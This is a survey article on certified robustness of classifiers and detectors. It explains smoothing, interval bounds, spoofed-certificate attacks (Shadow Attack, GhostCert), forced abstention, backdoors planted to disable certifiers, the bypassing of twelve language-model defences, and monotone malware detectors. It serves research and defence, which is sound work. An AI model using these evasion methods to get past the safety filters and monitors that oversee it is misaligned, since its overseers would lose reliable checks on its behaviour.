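# Certified robustness of detectors against adaptive adversaries

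## What a robustness certificate proves

A detector is a classifier that decides whether an input is harmful, fake or otherwise unwanted. Email providers use detectors against spam, antivirus companies use them against malicious programs, and AI companies use them to check the prompts sent to language models and the models' own behaviour. Most modern detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples. An attacker can often alter a harmful input slightly so that it stays harmful but the detector classifies it as harmless, which researchers call evasion. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to rule out evasion by mathematical proof. A certified detector comes with a guarantee that no alteration of a stated kind and size can change its classification of a given input.

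### Why testing was not enough

Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, describe an evasion attack as a search for an input that resembles the original but that a trained model gets wrong. The attacker changes only the input, not the training data or the model. The change can be small. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) measured an ordinary network's lead for the winning class as they changed a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The lead fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, on a scale where changing a single pixel value from black to white is a distance of 1.

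Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker can do, so a serious evaluation begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one it is unclear what would refute the defender's claim. A malware author, for instance, wants malicious programs to pass as benign and may not care whether benign programs are flagged as malicious. The attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the detector's decisions, to white-box access, where the attacker has the model and all its parameters. The paper advises defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. A defender may keep a small secret, such as new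 random numbers for each input, but should not rely on hiding the method.

Most researchers assume the attacker can make only small changes, which they measure by a distance. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between two lists of pixel values, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting attackers to small changes matches real threats poorly, but defend it as a useful exercise because a detector that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

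An adaptive adversary knows the defence and designs the attack against it. For years, many defenders tested only against existing attacks and published when those failed. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that those particular attacks did not work. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

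Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a seemingly robust network by altering an image of the digit eight, using a standard method that follows the model's gradients towards higher error. After 200 steps and ten random restarts, the network still classified the image as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an alteration within the same size limit that the network classified as a two. Some defences made such false assurance more likely by distorting the gradients, so that gradient-based attacks missed adversarial inputs that still existed.

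By 2020 most defenders had accepted that they should test against adaptive attacks, but defences tested this way were still being broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no defences had adaptive tests in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by the time they wrote. They selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one using existing tools. Often the defenders had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. For most of the thirteen, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model.

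Tests of image classifiers have become more uniform since then. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks that need no hand-tuning into a package called AutoAttack. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, they re-evaluated more than 50 defended models with it and obtained lower accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which also uses it.

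Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve language-model defences, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Researchers had usually tested such defences with a fixed list of old attack prompts or a generic attack run on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues consider that worse than image-classifier testing a decade earlier. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much credit a language model's safety filter deserves for refusals, says that this is now being corrected.

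Newer audits also measure more than average robustness. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately mislabelled 1% of a network's training pictures, trained the network with a standard hardening method, and then searched for small changes to those pictures that would restore the original labels. The search succeeded on 91.10% of the mislabelled pictures whose false labels the network had learned. A conventional attack with the same size limit succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary pictures. Jung and Szyller chose the mislabelled pictures for their fragility, so the 91.10% doesn't estimate how often an outside attacker would succeed, but it gives some idea of how much more vulnerable some pictures can be than the average.

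Jung and Szyller also point out that one counterexample inside the stated limits refutes a certificate, whereas no single evasion can refute a claim such as "90% accuracy under attack", because that claim already allows for failures.

### The form of a certificate

Write f(x) for the detector's verdict on an input x, and S(x) for a set of altered versions of x. A certificate is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

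S(x) is the certified set. Where it consists of everything within some distance R of x, R is the certified radius.

A certificate proves that the detector returns the verdict f(x) on every input in S(x), however an attacker finds that input. Even an attacker who has the detector's parameters, has read the proof and has unlimited computing power must end up with some input x′, and if x′ lies in S(x), the verdict on it is f(x). A certificate therefore covers every adaptive adversary who stays inside S(x), including one who uses a method nobody has invented yet.

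Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier, which divides its inputs with a flat boundary, is easy to certify. The distance from an input x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w holds the weights and b is a constant, and no change shorter than this distance can move x across the boundary. If most inputs lie close to the boundary, though, the certificates are correct but of little use, because they cover only very small changes.

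Robustness is hard to prove for neural networks. S(x) has too many members to check one at a time, and exact verification of the common ReLU networks (ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero) is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take impractically long in the worst case. Practical methods are therefore inexact. They may fail to certify an input that is robust, but they should never certify one that is not. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) groups them into relaxation methods, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, and ranks the last two highest for L2 changes.

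### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a certified classifier from any existing one. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority label. The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel value shifts by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee that this yields. Let p be a lower bound, above 0.5, on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning verdict. Then no change of L2 length less than

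R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority verdict. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that point is 2.326, and R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. For comparison, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8.

The proof runs roughly as follows. An attacker's change, of length d, shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The defender knows only one thing about the underlying classifier, namely that it gives the winning verdict on at least a share p of the original cloud. So consider all the classifiers that fit this fact, and ask which of them would lose the most votes when the cloud moves. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, identifies the worst one: it has a flat boundary at right angles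 to the shift. Its winning share after the shift is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the worked example, a shift of 1.0 leaves this worst classifier with Φ(0.326), or about 63% of the votes. At about 1.16 the vote is tied, and at 1.5 the share falls to a quarter. Since even the worst candidate keeps its majority up to R, the real classifier must keep it too. Cohen and colleagues also showed that R is the largest radius that can be certified without knowing more about the classifier, because for any larger shift, some classifier with the same vote at x would switch.

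The theorem depends on the true value of p, which nobody can compute for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning verdict and another 100,000 to estimate p, accepting a chance of at most 0.1% that the certificate was false. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, this took 110 seconds per picture. Large radii require especially many copies. Certifying a radius of 4σ at that level of confidence takes on the order of 100,000, even when every copy agrees.

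### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is deterministic. It replaces each input value with the interval of values within ε of it, then computes intervals that bound the outputs of each layer in turn.

Most layers multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights W and add a constant b. If μ holds the midpoints of the incoming intervals and r their half-widths, the outgoing ones are

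μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The signs go because the attacker may push each value in whichever direction does most harm, so the uncertainties add up. Between these layers sit activation functions such as ReLU. They never decrease as their input rises, so it suffices to apply them to the two ends of each interval.

Suppose a toy detector has two input values, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, and ε = 0.1. One unit computes 2a − b, with midpoint 1.0 and half-width 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so its interval runs from 0.7 to 1.3. Another computes b − a, with midpoint −0.4 and half-width 0.2, so its interval runs from −0.6 to −0.2. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and turns the second into exactly 0. If the harmfulness score is the first unit's output minus the second's minus 0.5, it must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a positive score means "harmful", the detector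 gives that verdict for every permitted change, and this calculation is the certificate. With several classes, the lowest possible score of the predicted class must exceed the highest possible score of every other class.

Interval bounds can be much wider than the true range of values. Suppose two units both carry the value a, whose interval is 0.2 wide, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two as independent and returns −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate over many layers, and for an arbitrary network the final intervals are often too wide to certify anything. Gowal and colleagues solved much of this problem by training the network to have tight bounds, penalising it for its worst-case scores and raising ε slowly from zero. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.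 On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the share of test pictures that were misclassified or lacked a proof fell from a previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%, a record in 2018.

### Certified accuracy, its price, and abstention

Each certificate covers only one input, so researchers evaluate a whole detector by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least a given size. This is a lower bound on the share that the detector would still classify correctly under any permitted change up to that size, since some inputs without a certificate are also robust.

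Certified accuracy can mislead when it is reported alone. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer can certify that answer at every radius. If 95% of the mail in a mailbox is legitimate, a spam filter that lets everything through has a certified accuracy of 95% at every radius, yet it catches no spam. For a detector, the useful figures are therefore the certified accuracy on harmful inputs and the ordinary false alarm rate.

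Robustness also lowers accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Lipschitz networks provide a good current measure of this loss. They have a built-in limit, the Lipschitz constant L, on how much their scores can change per unit of change in the input. Once L is known, dividing the gap between the top two scores by √2·L gives a certified L2 radius, with a single pass and no sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to networks of one to two billion parameters and improved on earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. The table compares its best results with the original smoothing results.

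| Work | Test pictures | Certified L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz, 2026 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |

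Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each ImageNet radius. The network trained for a radius of 1.0 was 16 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the one trained for 36/255 (about 0.14), and fewer than a quarter of its predictions were both correct and certified. The losses were much smaller on CIFAR-10, an easier task for which they added computer-generated training images.

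The 2019 smoothing results are still higher at radius 1.0, though those certificates hold only with high probability and require a great many passes through the network per picture. An improved version of smoothing first cleans the noisy copies with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists ImageNet certified accuracies of 54.3% and 29.5% for this version, at two radii. It takes more than eight times as long as plain smoothing.

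These results are all for images, and they don't carry over easily to language models. Today's language models are built on the transformer architecture, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. A transformer's attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant unless they are redesigned.

A certified detector may also abstain, giving no verdict when it cannot certify one. In everyday use, a smoothed classifier takes a vote over a modest number of noisy copies of the input and abstains if the vote is too close. At a noise level of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' program abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

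An attacker can raise the abstention rate. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a change just inside the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie, so that the program abstains repeatedly. The theorem still holds, because the true majority has not changed. But the operator of a spam filter must still decide where to send the message. Sending abstentions to the inbox lets the attacker's message through, while sending them to the bin also discards any legitimate message that splits the vote.

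### Three ways a certified detector can still fail

The most obvious way to evade a certified detector is to make a change outside S(x), the set of inputs the certificate covers. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees alters almost every pixel and can easily exceed an L2 radius of 1, though a person sees the same scene. A malware author can change a program in any way that preserves its behaviour, and a spammer can write a new message. The certificate also doesn't guarantee a safety margin beyond the radius. With a linear classifier, there is always a change just beyond the radius that flips the verdict.

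The theorem remains true in all these cases. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model "is not a break of the defense", though they call such work important because it may show that the defence has limited practical use. That distinction seems right, but whoever deploys the detector still needs to know whether real attackers have any reason to stay inside S(x). Some designers choose the set with that in mind, as with monotone malware detectors, whose harmfulness score can never fall when content is added.

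A detector can also fail because its verdict on the unaltered input was already wrong. A certificate proves that a verdict is stable but, as Brau and colleagues state bluntly, not that it is correct. If the detector classifies a malicious program as harmless and certifies the result, the proof is still valid, but it guarantees the same mistake on every program in the certified set.

Certified accuracy counts a certified but wrong prediction as an error, because the testers know the right labels. A deployed detector has no such labels. It also sees only the input it receives, not the original from before any tampering, so it computes a certificate centred on whatever the attacker sent. An attacker can therefore obtain a spoofed certificate, which is a valid certificate for an input that the attacker has already caused to be misclassified. Operators therefore cannot assume that a certified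 prediction is trustworthy.

A certificate may be worthless if the running system does not satisfy the proof's assumptions. The proofs assume exact real numbers, a fixed model and, for smoothing, properly random noise. A program rounds its arithmetic, and it may reuse random numbers or shrink an image before classifying it when the proof measured distance only on the shrunken version. The verdict can then change even though the attacker stayed within the certified limits, because the theorem does not describe the system making the decisions. Testing is therefore useful even for certified systems, and Jung and Szyller include a search for counterexamples inside the certified region in their audit. For smoothing, a single counterexample does not prove that the system is faulty, because a procedure with a 0.1% error allowance can occasionally issue a false certificate while working as designed.

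## Image classifiers that certify a wrong label

The first spoofed certificates were for image classifiers. The attacked pictures look like ordinary photographs to a person, but the classifier certifies a wrong label for them. The attacks are possible because the certificates measure change by pixel distance, which poorly reflects what people notice.

### Pixel distance and what people see

A standard ImageNet input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 values. Hardly anyone would notice if every value were darkened by two brightness steps out of 255, but the L2 distance would be about 3.0, because it combines the tiny changes across the whole picture. That is three times the radius of 1.0 at which Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 37%.

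A change can also be small in distance and obvious to the eye. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19. Random noise at the same distance, spread over the picture, was imperceptible. Any choice of radius therefore allows one of two errors. A classifier robust to every change at that distance must label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one robust only to smaller changes may give a wrong label because of noise that nobody can see.

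Tramèr and colleagues then found the same problem in a certified network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network had a proof that its accuracy on the test digits would stay at 87% or more as long as no pixel value changed by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They altered digits within that limit so that people would read them differently, and asked 40 people to label the results. On 100 digits altered by a program, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same even when the right label had changed.

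Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a better distance, one that would solve this problem, is as hard as the original classification task. Suppose a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Its designer would already have a perfect classifier, because giving each new image the label of its nearest labelled example would never produce a mistake.

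### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, were the first to attack the certificate as well as the label. An ordinary attack moves an image just across the boundary between two classes. A smoothed classifier often gives such an image a small certified radius or abstains, because the noisy copies receive different labels. The Shadow Attack moves the image much further, until nearly all the noisy copies receive the same wrong label. The change has to be larger than the certified radius, so Ghiasi and colleagues kept it inconspicuous by allowing only smooth variations in light and shade, with little shift in colour. In one example, the altered image still looks like a black swan, but the classifier labels it a hook and certifies a large radius.

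They tested two versions of the attack on Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One could only make pixels lighter or darker, and it succeeded on 98.5% of the test images on which the classifier had not abstained. The other could also change the colours slightly, and it succeeded on all of them. The table gives the mean certified radius for natural images and for attacked images that the classifier mislabelled.

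| Images | Noise level σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

By the smoothing formula, a radius of 0.65 at σ = 0.5 means that at least 90% of the noisy copies received the wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the spoofed radii are larger on average than the natural ones. This is true in five of the seven rows of their table, but on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels the natural images had much larger radii, possibly because they tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet image to save computing time. A more thorough search might have found larger spoofed radii.

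Requiring a minimum certified radius would not reliably filter out attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a minimum of 0.5 would exclude about half of the natural images and let most of the attacked ones through. A minimum would work better on ImageNet at σ = 1.0, but the radii vary a great deal from image to image. If they are normally distributed in both groups, a minimum of 0.96 would stop about five in six attacked images but also more than four in ten natural ones. Adversarial training doesn't remove the problem either. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial images, and at σ = 0.5 the attacked images had a mean radius of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the natural ones.

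These certificates all rely on random sampling, but the attack does not require it. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines interval bound propagation with tighter linear bounds and issues deterministic certificates. Subtracting the reported error rates from 100% gives the average shares of natural CIFAR-10 images certified with the right label and of attacked images certified with a wrong one.

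| Certified L∞ radius | Networks | Natural: right label, certified | Attacked: wrong label, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | nine small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | eight large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | nine small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | eight large | 29% | 33% |

On average, these networks certified wrong labels on attacked images slightly more often than right labels on natural ones. The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, which does not match its table. Attacks that aimed only at a wrong label did much worse, with error rates about 50% higher. The certificate requirement does seem to stop many attackers who ignore it, but an adaptive adversary will try to satisfy it.

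### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack makes large changes, with an L2 length of about 13 in two published ImageNet examples. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2025; final version in the AAAI proceedings, March 2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues asked whether smaller changes would work. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier, follows the natural outlines of objects, and keeps the total change within a fixed length. It assumes white-box access, including knowledge of the noise level.

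In one example from Vo and colleagues, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label with a change of length 13.28, and GhostCert obtained 1.23 with a change of length 4. Vo and colleagues computed their certificates from 1,000 noisy copies, which can yield a radius of at most 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If the example used that noise level, the classifier gave the wrong label to every noisy copy of the GhostCert image.

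For each combination of defence and noise level, they attacked 100 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified. They tested three defences:

- a single smoothed network;
- a smoothed ensemble, which averages the outputs of three networks;
- DensePure, which cleans the noisy copies with a diffusion model before a large transformer classifies them.

Vo and colleagues count success in two ways. When the attacker would accept any wrong label, their appendix counts every image that the classifier no longer certifies under its original label. This includes images on which the classifier abstains, even though the attacker has not spoofed a certificate for them. When the attacker wants one particular wrong label, only a certificate for that label counts, so the second measure is better evidence of spoofing.

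Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert reached nearly 100% on the first measure and over 80% on the second, compared with about 40% and just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. More noise made the attack harder. In a smaller test on 20 images at σ = 0.5, a change of length 2 succeeded on 35% of images by the first measure and on none by the second. A change of length 10 succeeded on 90% and 30%, respectively.

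Vo and colleagues conclude that DensePure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, is still the most effective of the three defences. But at σ = 0.25 it did not withstand the strongest attacks. GhostCert's success rate against it by the first measure ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the size of the change, while the Shadow Attack's was between 30% and 65%.

Vo and colleagues give little evidence for their claim that their changes are imperceptible. They showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, pairs of pictures, one made by GhostCert and one by the Shadow Attack, and asked which looked more natural. On average, 74% chose GhostCert's picture when the change had length 2, and between 58% and 69% did for the larger sizes. This shows that GhostCert's pictures look more natural than the Shadow Attack's, but not that people would fail to notice the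 changes, because nobody compared the attacked pictures with the originals.

### Forcing a certified classifier to abstain

When GhostCert failed to obtain a spoofed certificate, it often made the classifier abstain. The image had moved close to a boundary between classes, but not far enough past it for the classifier to certify the wrong label. Vo and colleagues call this a denial of service, the security term for an attack that makes a system unavailable without taking control of it. Against the single network at σ = 0.5, attacks aimed at a particular label caused abstention on 84% of images with a change of length 2 and on 68% with length 4. Larger changes caused fewer abstentions, 38% at length 8 and 45% at length 10.

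An attacker can make a certified classifier withhold a label without leaving the certified limits, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledged. In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that reject any input for which they cannot certify a radius of ε. Suppose a photograph lies 1.5ε from the nearest class boundary. It passes the check, and no change of length ε can alter its label. But such a change can bring it within 0.5ε of the boundary, where the classifier rejects a picture that it would have labelled correctly. To be safe from this attack, a photograph must lie at least 2ε from every boundary. A better proof method would not help, because the attack works even against a certifier that never misses a robust input. Leino and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on leading certified networks.

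The attack can also begin during training. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, planted a hidden weakness that took effect only when the attacker added a certain mark to an input. In one version the attacker supplied the victim with a finished model, and in the other the attacker only slipped some tampered examples into the training data. Tampering with 1% of the training data reduced the share of predictions that the certifier could prove robust by as much as 95 percentage points when the mark was present. The certifier could no longer prove anything about most marked inputs, though it issued no false proofs. Existing defences against hidden triggers had little or no effect.

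How much harm this does depends on what handles the inputs on which the classifier abstains. If a human reviews them, the attacker can overload the reviewer, and if a simpler model classifies them, the attacker can choose which images it receives. Lorenz and colleagues note that research on certification had rarely specified what happens after an abstention, and that tests before deployment would not reveal their attack, because certified accuracy on clean test images is a poor guide to performance on images carrying the attacker's mark.

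### Certificates as information for the attacker

An attacker can also use a certified radius to rule out changes that are bound to fail. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses this to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label with its own certificate. The paper compares the attack with existing ones, including projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that does not use certificates. The table gives the results against smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.5.

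| Images | Attack | Success rate | Median L2 length of successful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | using certificates | 90% | 2.02 |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | using certificates | 91% | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | using certificates | 63% | 1.14 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 |

Using certificates made the changes 7% smaller on MNIST and 10% smaller on CIFAR-10, and the two attacks succeeded about equally often on both. The much larger difference in medians on ImageNet may be exaggerated, because the medians cover only successful attacks and the attack that used certificates failed on more pictures, possibly those that needed the largest changes. Comparing the methods picture by picture is fairer, and the attack that used certificates still found the smallest change of any method tested in 84% of the ImageNet pictures on which it succeeded. It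 took 4.5 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 51 for PGD.

These attacks did not break any certificate, because the successful changes were longer than the certified radius, typically by 56% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 100% on ImageNet. Cullen and colleagues point out that such attacks also help defenders. The smallest successful change must lie between the certified radius and the size of the change the attack found, so the gap between the two is the most that better proofs could add to the certified radius.

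One recommended defense is to keep certificates confidential. The operator should release only the label, because anyone who knows the noise level can calculate the certified radius from the vote shares. This makes sense for a classifier behind a web service, but it doesn't stop a white-box attacker, who can compute every certificate from the model itself. It is also hard to reconcile with Kerckhoffs' principle.

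### What a large radius is evidence of

Ghiasi and colleagues describe the spoofed certificates as "still technically correct", and Vo and colleagues agree. Neither group claims to have disproved a theorem. It is a mistake, though, to treat a large radius as evidence that the label is right.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field's language encourages this mistake. Papers often describe a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is true only when the input is untouched and its label correct. Academic testers can check this, but an operator can't, and so can't tell whether a certificate gives the distance from a natural image to an attacked one or from an attacked image back to a natural one. Cullen and colleagues warn that certified models may offer "more security theater than actual security" if operators trust the word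 "guarantee" and drop other precautions. In their view, the only reliable information an operator currently gets from the procedure is the absence of a certificate. Even that is hard to interpret, because an attacker can cause it and many natural images lack a certificate anyway.

The most careful defence of certification is an earlier paper, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023). It shows that a certificate centred on an attacked image proves something useful, provided the attacker has changed the image by no more than ε. The original image then lies within ε of the attacked one, so a certificate of radius ε around the attacked image also covers the original. The attack has therefore failed, because the classifier must give both images the same label.

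If the classifier labels the original image correctly, a spoofed certificate gives the operator a true lower limit on the size of the attacker's change. For example, a radius of 1.23 issued for a wrong label means the attacker changed the image by at least 1.23. The limit's usefulness depends on whether changes of that size are difficult to make or easy to notice, and darkening an ImageNet picture by a single brightness step is already a change of 1.5.

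Like Carlini and colleagues, Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers need not stay within a small pixel distance, but they defend robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement. They add that nobody can formally define "looks the same". A designer could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both at once. They also concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway.

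The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about how operators will interpret it. Cullen and colleagues grant that any certificate improves security somewhat, but expect complacency to cancel the gain. This is a conjecture, since they offer no study of how operators behave. The experiments do show that the certified radius is not a usable measure of confidence in the label when an attacker cares about how an image looks and not about its pixel distance from the original.

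An operator who wants a certificate for every incoming image must also be able to compute it on the spot. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too computationally demanding for this and favour Lipschitz networks, which need only one pass. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), smoothing still scales best to large datasets and models and gives higher certified accuracy than the alternatives. The paper proposes using the computationally demanding certificates only to calibrate a lighter test, which then approves or rejects most inputs. The calibration limits how often the lighter test wrongly approves an input on average. This is a weaker guarantee than a certificate for each image, and an attacker has no reason to choose average inputs.

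### Certificates for rotation, colour and blur

Another response is to certify against changes that people consider harmless. The preprint of *TSS* (2020) explains that changes such as rotation and brightening are too large in pixel distance for ordinary smoothing. Its method randomises the change instead. To certify against changes in brightness, for example, the defender classifies many copies of the picture at random brightness levels and takes the majority label. An attacker who brightens the picture shifts the range of copies by a fixed amount, just as a change in pixels shifts the noisy copies in ordinary smoothing, so a similar proof applies. The certificate then covers all brightness changes up to some limit, however large they are in pixel distance.

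Rotation is harder to certify than brightness. Brightening a picture by 10 steps and then by 20 is the same as brightening it by 30, as long as no value reaches the end of the scale. But a computer that rotates a picture has to estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones, so turning it by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30. The proof has to allow for these errors. The published version of *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet against all rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. A real attacker might well use such rotations, and no practical L2 certificate comes close to covering them all. But the classifier still lacked a correct, certified answer for more than two-thirds of the pictures.

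*GSmooth* (2022) reported the first certified accuracy above zero for pixelation and several kinds of blur, including out-of-focus blur. Accuracy was lower for these than for simpler changes such as translation.

Certified accuracy falls when an attacker can combine more kinds of changes. *General Lipschitz* (2023) achieved a certified accuracy of 62% when an attacker could change both contrast and brightness by up to 40%. Certified accuracy fell to 20% when the attacker could combine a shift of up to three pixels, some blur, and small changes in brightness and contrast. None of the three other methods in the comparison provided a certificate for that combination.

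These certificates would probably not have stopped the attacks described above. They cover changes that a few numbers can specify, such as an angle or a brightness level applied to the whole picture. The Shadow Attack varies light and shade from place to place, and GhostCert changes selected objects, so neither fits a certificate for uniform brightness. Li and colleagues also tested their classifier against adaptive attacks and standard sets of image corruptions it was not designed for, and report that it was robust to both. These results are encouraging, but they do not prove robustness to the unforeseen corruptions.

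## Malware detectors that added content cannot fool

Malware authors have little reason to keep changes small, because nobody inspects a program's bytes by eye. An attacker can double the size of a file as long as the program still runs and does its damage, so a certificate that covers only small changes is of little use. Some designers therefore use a certified set that contains every file an attacker can make by adding any amount of content to the original without removing anything.

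### Why attackers add content

Many malware detectors use static analysis, examining a file without running it. Changing an arbitrary byte of a Windows program will most likely break it, but the file format permits sections that the program never uses. An attacker can mount an additive attack by filling these sections with material typical of legitimate software. The program behaves as before, but a detector that reads the whole file may give it a much lower harmfulness score.

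Additive attacks take little effort and are common. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, cite a survey in which nine out of ten studies on evading detectors of malicious PDF files used only additions. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, mention an additive attack on the phishing-page detector then built into Google Chrome. They also mention researchers who inserted content into malicious PDF files and cut the files' scores on one detector from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

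### The monotonicity theorem

In 2018 several researchers proposed monotone malware detectors, whose harmfulness score cannot fall when an attacker adds content. Incer and colleagues built one from decision trees, while Fleshman and colleagues used neural networks with no negative weights. Kouzemtchenko started from the same constraint in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, then tried to relax it to regain accuracy.

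The simplest version is a detector that checks a file for a list of features, with xᵢ = 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. It computes

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and flags the file as malware if s(x) is above zero. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. During training, the designer resets any negative weight to zero after each step, so every wᵢ ends up at zero or above. The constant b can still be negative, and it has to be, or the detector would flag everything.

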